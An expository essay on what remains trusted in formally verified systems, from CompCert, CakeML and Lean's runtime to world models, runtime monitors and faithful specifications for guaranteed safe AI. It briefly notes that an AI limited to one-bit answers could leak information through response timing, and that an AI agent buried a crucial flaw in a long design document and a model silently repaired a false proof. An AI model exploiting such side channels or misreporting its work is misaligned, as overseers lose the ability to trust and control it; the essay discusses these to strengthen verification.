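CompCert, the verified C compiler that the seL4 team considered using, guards against accidental compiler bugs. Its theorem states that if CompCert compiles a program with no undefined behavior, the assembly code behaves as the source prescribes. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated C programs and found bugs in CompCert as well, but only in its unverified parts.

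Monniaux and Boulmé later examined everything that could still make CompCert produce wrong code:

- **Rocq and OCaml.** Rocq checks the proof, an unverified program translates CompCert from Rocq into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler compiles it.
- **The meaning of C.** Partly unverified code turns the source text into the form that the theorem is about. In one case it confused two variables with the same name and reserved three bytes instead of four.
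- **The last steps to assembly code.** The verified part produces a data structure. Unverified code expands some of its instructions into several others and prints the result as text.
- **The surroundings.** An ordinary assembler and linker finish the job, and code from other compilers has to follow the same conventions for passing data. CompCert also assumes that requests for memory never fail.

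None of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé found in CompCert were in the verified parts. Most were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions. A version for one processor printed "and" where the verified part had produced "nand", which gives the opposite result. On four kinds of processor, an error in copying blocks of memory produced wrong code without warning. They found no bug caused by the translation into OCaml, although researchers worry about it a lot. They recommend ordinary engineering methods, namely systematic tests of the printing code and of the assembly model.

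Engineers weigh these risks differently. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that relies on CompCert and strictly avoids its unproved extensions. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool that verifies automatically generated C code but trusts Clang, an ordinary compiler. Its developers argue that Clang is well tested and that their generator uses only a simple subset of C. This argument is reasonable for accidental compiler bugs but does not address Thompson's attack. The tool also leaves users to ensure that changing Clang's version or settings would not change what the program does.

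CakeML removes more from the trusted base than CompCert does. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a compiler that takes a program through 12 intermediate languages, with a proof that covers the whole translation. The developers also ran the compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant HOL4, where every step of the calculation is a logical inference. This produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the code behaves like the verified compiler. No other compiler translated it, so Thompson's attack cannot reach it directly. An unverified compiler still produced HOL4 itself, but to exploit this, an attacker would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML.

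### The runtime

In April 2026, a test of lean-zip showed how a fault in the runtime, which manages a program's memory, can undermine verified code. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean. One of its theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports how Claude attacked the program over a weekend. The author had removed the theorems so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude ran 16 programs that fed it altered files, for a total of about 105.8 million runs, and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two other bugs.

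One bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into that space, overwriting the memory that followed. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size could trigger this. The bug affected every program that read files this way, in every version of Lean 4 up to then. According to the Lean Language Reference, a release on 14 April fixed it and added checks to similar calculations, so that future overflows cause a crash instead.

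The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP file headers, and nobody had proved anything about that code. It accepted whatever size a header gave without checking it, so a small file could make the program run out of memory and stop.

Running out of memory is harmless in a proof checker because the proof isn't accepted, but overwritten memory could change the verdict. Lean4lean and con-leche are Lean programs, so they use Lean's runtime. If either had taken a length from an untrusted proof file without checking it, its soundness proof would not have protected against an overwrite. Con-ron, the Rust version of con-leche, gives users a second build that does not depend on Lean's compiler.

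### From the program to the circuit

In a verified stack, a single theorem covers all the layers from the application to the hardware. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, built one from CakeML and a simple processor of their own, called Silver. For a program that counts words, they combined three results:

- The CakeML program computes the right number of words.
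- The machine code behaves as the CakeML program prescribes, though it may run out of memory and stop early.
- The processor's circuit, described in the hardware language Verilog, executes machine code as Silver's instruction set prescribes.

The combined theorem states that if the machine code and the input text start in memory, the circuit eventually halts, and its output is either the right answer or, if memory ran out, at most the beginning of that answer. Users do not have to trust the definition of the instruction set, because it only connects the compiler's proof with the processor's and does not appear in the theorem. They do not have to trust an operating system either, because the program runs directly on the processor with a small amount of verified code for input and output.

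The researchers loaded the design onto an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and ran a proof checker and the CakeML compiler on it. Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal meaning of Verilog, the description of the memory outside the processor, the commercial software that turned the Verilog into a configuration for the chip, and the chip itself.

Silver has its own instruction set and receives all its input before it starts. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, consider such simplifications a weakness of earlier verified stacks. They verified a light-bulb controller's application, device drivers, compiler and processor in a single Rocq proof. The controller uses RISC-V, a standard instruction set. It also reacts to its surroundings as it runs, which is closer to what a braking car needs.

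### A proof about an operating system's machine code

Larger programs need an operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Claude wrote the proofs, which have about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, though other tools generated more than a fifth of those lines. The work took 102 days, and the Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000.

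The theorem is about the machine code compiled from xv6, not its source. If the compiler or linker had made a mistake that made the theorem false, the proof would have failed, so both are outside the trusted base. The theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds with eight processor cores running at once, and even if the power fails at any moment. But a system that never prints anything would also satisfy the theorem, and the proof does not show that programs cannot read each other's secrets.

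Working at this level exposed mistakes that are invisible in C. For example, after xv6 loaded a new program, a processor could keep executing instructions from an earlier program that had used the same memory, because they were still in its instruction cache. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs.

The drawback of this approach is that every change to the source changes the machine code and breaks parts of the proof. The researchers updated the proof for 26 new versions of xv6. The typical update took an AI agent 35 minutes and would have taken people weeks of tedious work.

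The trusted base consists of Rocq, a script that copies the machine code into Rocq, the command that lists the axioms, and the definitions in the theorem. For the theorem about what users see on the screen, these definitions include 21,212 lines that describe a RISC-V processor and 4,627 lines on memory, devices and permitted output. Together they are almost four times as long as the kernel's source. This is still an improvement over an unverified kernel, because its users have to trust the processor anyway, and one description of a processor can serve many programs.

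A mistake in these definitions can easily go unnoticed. At one stage, the theorem about power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents whenever the machine restarted. The theorem therefore did not cover the case that mattered, a disk that a crash had left half-written, and a list of axioms would not have revealed the problem. An agent had recorded it in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

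### The model and the chip

A proof about hardware applies to a description of the hardware, and that description can be wrong. The xv6 proof relies on the official RISC-V model, which allowed one core to restore another program's access to a piece of memory just after a different core had removed it. The model's developers agreed that this was an error.

If a model rules out something that the real chip does, engineers can prove theorems that are false of the chip. Monniaux and Boulmé give an example from a version of CompCert, in whose model a certain instruction returned 0 if a program used it to read past the end of its data. The real processor checks only whole pages of memory, so the instruction could return whatever was stored there, but all the proofs still succeeded with the wrong model.

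Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore tested their model against an emulator, a commercial circuit board and a simulated processor design. They ran 77 short programs, checked whether the model allowed every result, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model handled disk requests in order, but the emulator sometimes reordered them. They corrected this and repaired the proof, but they did not correct the official model's description of a cache for memory addresses, which prescribes one design. A processor with a different cache may behave in ways the theorem does not cover.

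Such tests can find errors in a model but cannot show that it is complete. They also don't protect against a chip that wears out or one whose maker has hidden something in it.

### Evidence that a check ran

Suppose a supplier tells a car maker that its computer has checked the proof about the braking network. The car maker can ask for evidence in three ways.

It can ask for the proof and rerun the check on different machines, as Pollack recommended. This removes the supplier's computer from the trusted base without adding anything to it.

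With hardware attestation, the supplier's processor signs a statement identifying the program it loaded, using a secret key that the processor's manufacturer built in. The car maker only has to check the signature, but it has to trust the processor's manufacturer, the secrecy of the key, and the circuits and software that identify the program. The signature also doesn't show that the program ran correctly. It remains valid even if a memory fault changes the verdict from "rejected" to "accepted".

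A cryptographic proof of a computation is a short piece of data that convinces a recipient that the result is right, without a rerun and without trust in the machine that produced it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, outlines how to produce such proofs for conditions written in logic. The method translates each condition into a calculation that gives 0 if the condition is true and a positive number if it is false:

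- "s = t" becomes (s − t)².
- A comparison such as "d > 29" becomes 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two results, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is 0 if either is 0.
- "For every reading" becomes the sum over all readings.

At 20 metres per second, the braking network must satisfy "d > 29 or b = 1" for every obstacle distance d, where b is 1 if the network outputs "brake" and 0 otherwise. If an obstacle is 40 metres away and b = 0, the result is 0 × (0 − 1)² = 0. If an obstacle is 25 metres away and b = 0, the result is 1 × (0 − 1)² = 1, so the total can no longer be 0.

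Longer computations need a table in which each step has a column and a pointer to the earlier step it uses. A table showing that 2² = 4 also contains the steps 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1. A cryptographic system then proves that the total for the table is 0. In principle, the computation could be a run of a proof checker.

| Evidence | What leaves the trusted base | What enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning on different machines | The supplier's computer; any single machine | Nothing |
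| Hardware attestation | The supplier's word about which program it loaded | The chip's manufacturer, its key, and the code that identifies programs |
| Cryptographic proof | The supplier's computer and software | The cryptography, the translation into calculations, and the program that checks the result |

Rerunning the check is the best choice when the car maker can obtain the proof and has time to check it. A cryptographic proof is more useful when the supplier wants to keep the network's weights secret, since some cryptographic proofs reveal only that the condition holds. The car maker would then need evidence that the secret weights are the ones installed in the car. Gabbay's paper is a proposal, so the method still needs a full implementation.

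### Simple hardware for the checker

A large AI system needs many fast processors working in parallel, so it couldn't run on a processor like Silver. The designs of those fast processors are complicated and mostly secret. A proof checker only compares symbols and calculates with whole numbers, one step at a time, so any general-purpose processor with enough memory can run it. Speed also matters much less for the checker, because a check that takes a week only delays the car's sale by a week, while a network that answers a second too late can cause a crash.

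Memory is the main obstacle. Silver accepts about 5 megabytes of input, while the exported file for Lean's Mathlib is more than a thousand times as large. Certificates for small networks could fit, since Desmartin and colleagues tested their verified checker on proofs smaller than 5 megabytes.

The car's own processor stays in the trusted base even if the checker runs on simple hardware, because that processor has to work every time an obstacle appears. The braking network is small enough to run on a simple verified processor too, but a system that drives the whole car would probably not be.

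## Why does the world model stay in the trusted base?

A proof can show that the car stops in time if the world model W is true, but logic alone can't show that W matches the road. Suppose the car's makers lower the deceleration in W from 8 to 6 metres per second every second, to allow for worn brakes. From 20 metres per second, the car then needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33 metres to stop once the brakes act. If a wet road allows a deceleration of only 3, the car needs 67 metres, and after the first 33 it is still moving at 14 metres per second (51 km/h). The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because W assumes stronger braking than the road allows.

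Engineers could try to prove the figure of 6 from a more detailed model of tyres and asphalt. The guarantee would then depend on that model, and someone would have to compare it with real tyres. However many models the engineers add, they would still have to check the most basic one by measurement.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates the point with KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. Anyone can rename a provable model of a bouncing ball from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx. The proof still succeeds, but renaming the file doesn't make any car safer.

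### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. They rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column applies the levels to the braking car.

| Level | World model | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | A network trained on recorded drives, mostly on dry roads |
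| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, tested by whether it considers scientists' own models plausible | A system that rates the usual formula for braking distance as likely |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect, with probabilities, that human experts have fully checked | Brake engineers check every formula and figure |
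| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics | A proof derives the braking figure from the physics of tyres and roads |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The network outputs either 'brake' or 'do not brake'" |

Level 5 can't include stopping in time, because the brakes fail in some possible worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high for W, since nobody has derived its figures from physics. W fits better at Level 3, although it contains limits instead of probabilities. One system can also combine levels. For example, its model of its sensors can be stronger than its model of the people around it.

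Many AI researchers instead use "world model" to mean a learned representation that helps a system predict what will happen next. Most of these models would be at Level 1. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that they predict well but usually leave out the assumptions and operating limits that a safety argument depends on. For example, such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how a drop in visibility would change the safety of this particular car.

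### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubts about the world model in the guarantee. Suppose that a proof covers n steps of time, and that the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it is right at every step is then at least (1 − ε) multiplied by itself n times:

P(the specification holds) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

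With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.90 for 1,000 steps and 0.37 for 10,000. If the car takes ten steps per second, 10,000 steps last less than 17 minutes. For a car that drives 5,000 hours in its lifetime, a bound of 0.99 requires an ε of about 6 in 100 billion.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a crash. If the road is wet but no obstacle appears, W is wrong but there is no crash. However, the bound depends on the condition "given that it has been right so far". If the engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, and not how errors depend on each other, they can guarantee only 1 − nε, which is 0.90 for 1,000 steps and 0 for 10,000.

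The engineers have to estimate ε from evidence, so the estimate becomes part of the trusted base. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. The result may also stop applying if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

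Approving the system for a limited time, then verifying it again before it continues, makes n smaller and the proof easier. But ten approvals for 1,000 steps each expose passengers to as much risk as one approval for 10,000 steps. The risk falls only if each new approval uses fresh evidence about the world, such as a new brake measurement.

### Allowing every plausible behaviour

A world model can also be less specific. W predicts only that the brakes will provide at least a certain deceleration, not exactly how strongly they will act. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic. It allows a set of behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to cover all of them. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50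 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

The drawback is that the car has to be safe under the worst behaviour the model allows. The sensors report obstacles from 50 metres away, so the car's speed v has to satisfy 0.2v + v²/(2b) ≤ 50, where b is the weakest braking in the model.

| Weakest braking (m/s²) | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26.7 m/s (96 km/h) |
| 6 | 23.3 m/s (84 km/h) |
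| 3 | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |
| 1 | 9.8 m/s (35 km/h) |

A model that includes wet roads still lets the car drive at a practical speed, but one that includes ice would make it too slow for most roads. If the model allows total brake failure, no speed is safe. The engineers therefore have to exclude some conditions from the model, and they then also have to trust that those conditions won't occur on the real road.

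The same method can cover people without predicting what they will do. If pedestrians can walk towards the car at up to 2 metres per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with b = 6 has to brake 44 metres away instead of 37. An oncoming car at 20 metres per second would add 71 metres, which is beyond the range of the sensors.

It is much harder to set such limits on how people react to what an AI tells them. Ammann suggests limiting the message instead. An AI that must prove its answer is the only correct one can choose only whether to give it, so it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. One reader pointed out that the time it takes to answer could carry more information. This design therefore adds to the trusted base the assumption that no such side channel exists.

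### Deriving the model from physics

Tegmark and Omohundro propose models at Level 4. In the plan Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would prove that a simple model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning that it allows everything those laws allow. They would build the model in layers, much like scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. Physicists' theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, so the specification would also require the system to stay within those conditions. The main difficulty is the enormous amount of computation the plan would require.

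For the car, this could take the derivation of the braking figure, and any mistake in it, out of the trusted base. The laws of physics and the facts to which the engineers apply them would replace it. Physics can predict how a given tyre grips a given surface, but the laws alone do not determine whether there is oil on the road. A proof of the figure 6 would have to assume a list of possible surfaces, and that list could omit the wet road, just as W did.

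### Spreading belief over several models

As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, Yoshua Bengio's approach is to let an AI consider many theories and give each a probability based on the data. Suppose the car assigns 99% to the theory that the road is dry and allows braking at 6 metres per second squared, and 1% to the theory that it is wet and allows only 3. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and starts to brake with 37 metres left to stop, its estimated chance of a crash is 1%.

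New evidence changes the estimate. If the windscreen wipers are on in 90% of drives on wet roads and 5% of drives on dry ones, then switching them on raises the probability of a wet road to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%.

The car should then slow down. A single fixed model would have ignored the wipers.

The engineers now have to trust the starting probabilities, the data and the list of theories. If no theory on the list includes ice, the car gives ice a probability of zero whatever its sensors report. Calculating exact probabilities for a realistic list is also too slow, so Bengio's approach trains a neural network to approximate them. The approximation should approach the right answer with more computation, but Ammann acknowledges that the estimate at any given moment could be missing an important possibility. This guarantee is therefore weaker than a proved limit.

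### Restricting where the car drives

If engineers can't make the world model accurate everywhere, they can restrict the car to conditions where it is accurate, such as dry roads. These conditions are called an operational design domain (ODD). In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend very small ODDs, which they call micro-ODDs, as one way to depend less on AI components.

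The guarantee now depends on whatever decides that the road is dry. It also depends on the car being able to leave the dry-road domain safely, because rain can start while it is travelling at 20 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include a backup system in their driving example, with a simpler specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround an AI component with simpler "guards" that check its behaviour, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. But they acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car often needs AI too, to recognise other vehicles. The braking car avoids this need only because W includes the assumption that the car's sensors report every obstacle.

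### Checking the model while the car drives

The remaining option is to compare the model with the world during the drive. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and Platzer, derives the checks for this from the model and its safety proof, and proves that they are sufficient. If every observation so far has passed, the system has been safe so far. The checks can also expose a bad model. The proof about the bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and Platzer notes that a real ball violates the resulting check.

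Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, turned such checks into machine code and tested them on a small robot that has to stop in front of obstacles. An untrusted program chooses the robot's speed, and two monitors check what happens:

- **The controller monitor** examines each speed before the robot adopts it. A speed of 0 always passes. Any other speed passes only if it is at most V and the obstacle is at least εV away, where V is the top speed and ε is now the longest time between two decisions. With V = 25 centimetres per second and ε = 0.22 seconds, the robot has to stop if the obstacle is less than 5.5 centimetres away.
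- **The plant monitor** examines the surroundings, which engineers call the plant. If t seconds have passed since the last decision and the speed is v, then t must be at most ε and the obstacle must be at least v(ε − t) away. That is how far the robot may still travel before it can decide again.

If the controller monitor rejects a speed, a verified fallback stops the robot, and the safety proof still applies. In one test, the untrusted program suddenly chose full speed near an obstacle, and the fallback took over. If the plant monitor fails, the world doesn't match the model, for example because the obstacle is moving towards the robot. The robot can still try to stop, but Bohrer and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee its safety in that case.

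The proof uses exact numbers, which a small computer cannot handle quickly. The program therefore stores a lower and an upper limit for each value. If the limits leave the result of a check undecided, the program treats the check as failed.

A similar plant monitor for the braking car could measure its speed v and the obstacle's distance d every 0.1 seconds. While the brakes act at full force, the new values v′ and d′ have to satisfy two conditions:

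- v′ ≤ v − 0.6, or v′ = 0, because the brakes should reduce the speed by at least 6 metres per second every second
- d′ ≥ d − 0.1v, because the obstacle should stand still.

On the wet road, the brakes reduce the speed from 20 to 19.7 metres per second in the first 0.1 seconds. The model allows at most 19.4, so the monitor raises an alarm. But the obstacle is now 31 metres away and the car needs another 65 metres to stop, so it crashes even though the monitor correctly detected the error.

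To prevent the crash, the car has to test the model before relying on it. It could briefly brake at full force while the road ahead is empty. If it measured a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it could slow to 16.7 metres per second before the next obstacle appeared. The engineers would then have to trust that the road doesn't become more slippery between tests.

A monitor also adds its own sensors, clock and code to the trusted base. For VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues list about 12,000 lines in the cores of two proof assistants, the translation of definitions between them, a parser, the arithmetic solvers, and the memory isolation between the monitor and the untrusted program. The sensors may be the weakest part. The robot's laser typically detected obstacles about 94% of the time, and a monitor that relies on the laser can't detect the ones it misses. *Verified Runtime Validation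 for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extended ModelPlex to systems that can't measure everything exactly, but engineers still have to supply correct limits on the measurement errors.

### Is a world model worth the effort?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't solve the original problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

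He is right that the problem remains, but moving it can help. A test driver can answer whether the brakes always slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second on a particular road, which is a more precise question than whether the car is safe. The proof also shows that the engineers can ignore any fact that isn't in W, as long as W is true. It doesn't help them think of wet roads, however, so they still need the direct questioning that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

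In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) goes further and doubts that anyone will soon obtain strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified properties of its landing software but not the Mars landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing. He also states that no engineered system has the kind of proof about its physical behaviour that the proposals describe.

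VeriPhy is a partial counterexample, because its theorem covers the robot's distance from obstacles as well as its software. But the theorem applies only while the surroundings follow the model, and the robot moves at walking pace or slower in a simple setting. Dickson is also less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues when he says they hope for a zero failure rate. Their definition allows a proved limit on the probability of harm, such as the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound. Ammann says that complete certainty and a mere estimate are not the only options.

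The sharpest disagreement is about machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, simulating one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes was a leading achievement. Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof of safety would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann replies that it would be enough to compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. Nobody would have to predict the course of an illness. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, as a cautious model should. But Dickson had already mentioned that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A virus that cannot enter cells by itself would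 pass Ammann's test, so the test supports a narrower claim than "this DNA is harmless".

Omohundro gives a better answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He says that he and Tegmark intended a biosafety board to approve a list of DNA sequences and a "gatekeeper" in the machine to block all others, and that they never intended a machine to work out which DNA is safe. The gatekeeper only has to compare strings of letters, which is simple enough to verify with a proof. People still have to trust the board's judgment of which sequences are safe, and trust that nobody can physically bypass the gatekeeper, but that is much less to trust than a model of the human body.

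The gatekeeper also avoids the problem Hatfield-Dodds raises, that a large AI model has far too many weights to reason about. Omohundro agrees that verifying such a model directly is unlikely to be practical, so the gatekeeper would instead check a proof about each output. For a physical system, that proof still needs a world model.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models until it was too late to matter. He was right to separate the two. AI systems have since made large proofs much easier to produce, including a proof about the operating system xv6. Yet the formal hardware model in that project differed from the machines the researchers used for testing. A road is harder to model than a processor, which is far simpler and was designed to follow a written description. Ammann expects AI to help experts write models and search for counterexamples, while people continue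 to check the result. This seems plausible, though such a search, like any test, can miss cases.

In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters defend the approach's feasibility by limiting it to well-understood, closed settings, but defend its importance by citing the need for rigorous guarantees about current or near-future AI. Ammann's account of its scope supports part of this criticism. She considers it suitable for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. She does not regard it as a complete solution, but argues that securing grids and supply chains would reduce the damage a hostile AI could do.

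Hatfield-Dodds also liked the idea of runtime monitors but said they would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This is his weakest objection, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether it is. Without the proof, engineers wouldn't know which measurements are enough to keep the robot safe.

He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant answered that the framework was less than a year old and that projects such as those funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) should serve as tests. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was paying researchers to develop a modelling language that combines probabilities with nondeterminism, so that one model could represent both how likely rain is and how weak the brakes might be in it. Such a language would make the assumptions easier to write down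 and review. A convincing demonstration would also have to show that, in a setting less tidy than the robot's, the assumptions are true often enough for the guarantee to be useful.

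## How can people tell whether a specification says what they mean?

Engineers can check a world model against measurements of the road, but they have no way to measure an intention. If they write what they mean by "the car stops in time" in formal logic, the result is another specification, which somebody still has to compare with what they mean.

Pollack, who argued that no machine can make this comparison, thought the problem might disappear in the distant future. If mathematicians did everything formally, they would build each new statement from definitions that everyone already accepted, and nobody would ask whether a string of symbols states Fermat's Last Theorem. Car makers could build a shared library of definitions too, but somebody would first have to decide that its definition of "stopped" matches what passengers mean.

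In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes formal verification as a mechanised form of the scepticism that mathematicians direct at each other's proofs. Verification checks only the proof, so a person still has to question whether the statement being proved says what they mean.

### Two wrong specifications

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. He gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Fermat's claim was about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false.

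A braking specification can go wrong in the opposite direction. As before, v is the speed in tenths of a metre per second and d is the distance in tenths of a metre:

```
theorem brakes_in_time (v d : Nat)
    (h : d - brakingDistance v < 0) : network v d = true
```

The engineer wants the network to brake whenever the obstacle is closer than the braking distance, and writes this precondition as "obstacle distance − braking distance < 0". But the distances are natural numbers, in tenths of a metre, and Lean returns 0 when subtracting natural numbers would give a negative result. At 20 metres per second, the braking distance is 29 metres. If the obstacle is 25 metres away, Lean calculates 250 − 290 = 0, and 0 is not less than 0. The precondition is false for every speed and distance, so the theorem is vacuously true. It holds for any network, including one that never brakes, and its proof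 takes one line.

The misstated Fermat theorem is too strong, so every attempt to prove it fails and somebody will look for the reason. The braking theorem is too weak, which only makes it easier to prove. A finished proof is therefore good evidence that a specification isn't too strong, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

Engineers can catch a vacuous precondition by looking for one example that satisfies it. The car's sensors can report only 125,751 combinations of speed and distance, so a program can try them all and find that none satisfies the precondition.

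### How much there is to read

The Fermat example takes only two lines of Lean, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

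Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for mistakes that would make the theorem false. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a given list. If a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But if a wrong definition added groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than intended and the proof would still succeed.

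The formal theorem can also be correct but different from the one in the paper, as with about 38 of OpenAI's October results. In one of those papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on exotic spheres, spaces with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One would be enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such sphere, while OpenAI claims in the papers that there are infinitely many.

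A formal theorem may also assume more than the theorem it is meant to formalise. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalising almost the entire paper. But the Lean version of the main theorem did not fully match the paper. In two branches, it relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. A list of axioms would not have revealed this, because hypotheses are part of a theorem's statement.

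Authors can make the comparison easier by recording the differences themselves. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches statements in the paper with their Lean versions. The table shows, for example, that one formal definition requires a degree of at least 7 where the paper requires 5. Readers can concentrate on these differences, but they have to trust that the table lists them all.

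### When the screen misleads the reader

Even a careful reader can be misled if the proof assistant displays a statement badly. *Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) named this problem after Pollack. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can read back any formula it prints and recover the same formula.

Suppose a proof assistant lets programs give a variable any name. For every number y, there is a number x with x = y. If someone names the second variable "x + 1", the screen shows this theorem as:

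there is a number x with x = x + 1

No whole number has this property. The kernel works correctly here, because it treats "x + 1" as a single variable, but anyone who reads the screen will take it for a sum. The system's own parser will also read it as a sum, so running the displayed text through the parser exposes the problem.

Kubota mentions in a message to Isabelle users that Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems this way. *HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency* (Adams, 2016) presents remedies from another proof assistant, HOL Zero. But reading text back can't detect every fault. If a system printed "true" as "false" and read "false" as "true", it would recover the original formula and still mislead readers. Pollack therefore wanted every system to have an official notation with simple, documented rules for reading and printing, even if its users work with a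 more convenient one.

Comparator compares theorems as data, so its comparison doesn't depend on how they appear on a screen. The engineers still need a reliable display if they read a supplier's definitions before accepting them.

### Limits on faithful translation

AI systems now translate much ordinary mathematics into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a translation can be unfaithful even if Lean accepts it. In one test they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² rather than (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factors when asked to write this proof in Lean, and Lean accepted the result.

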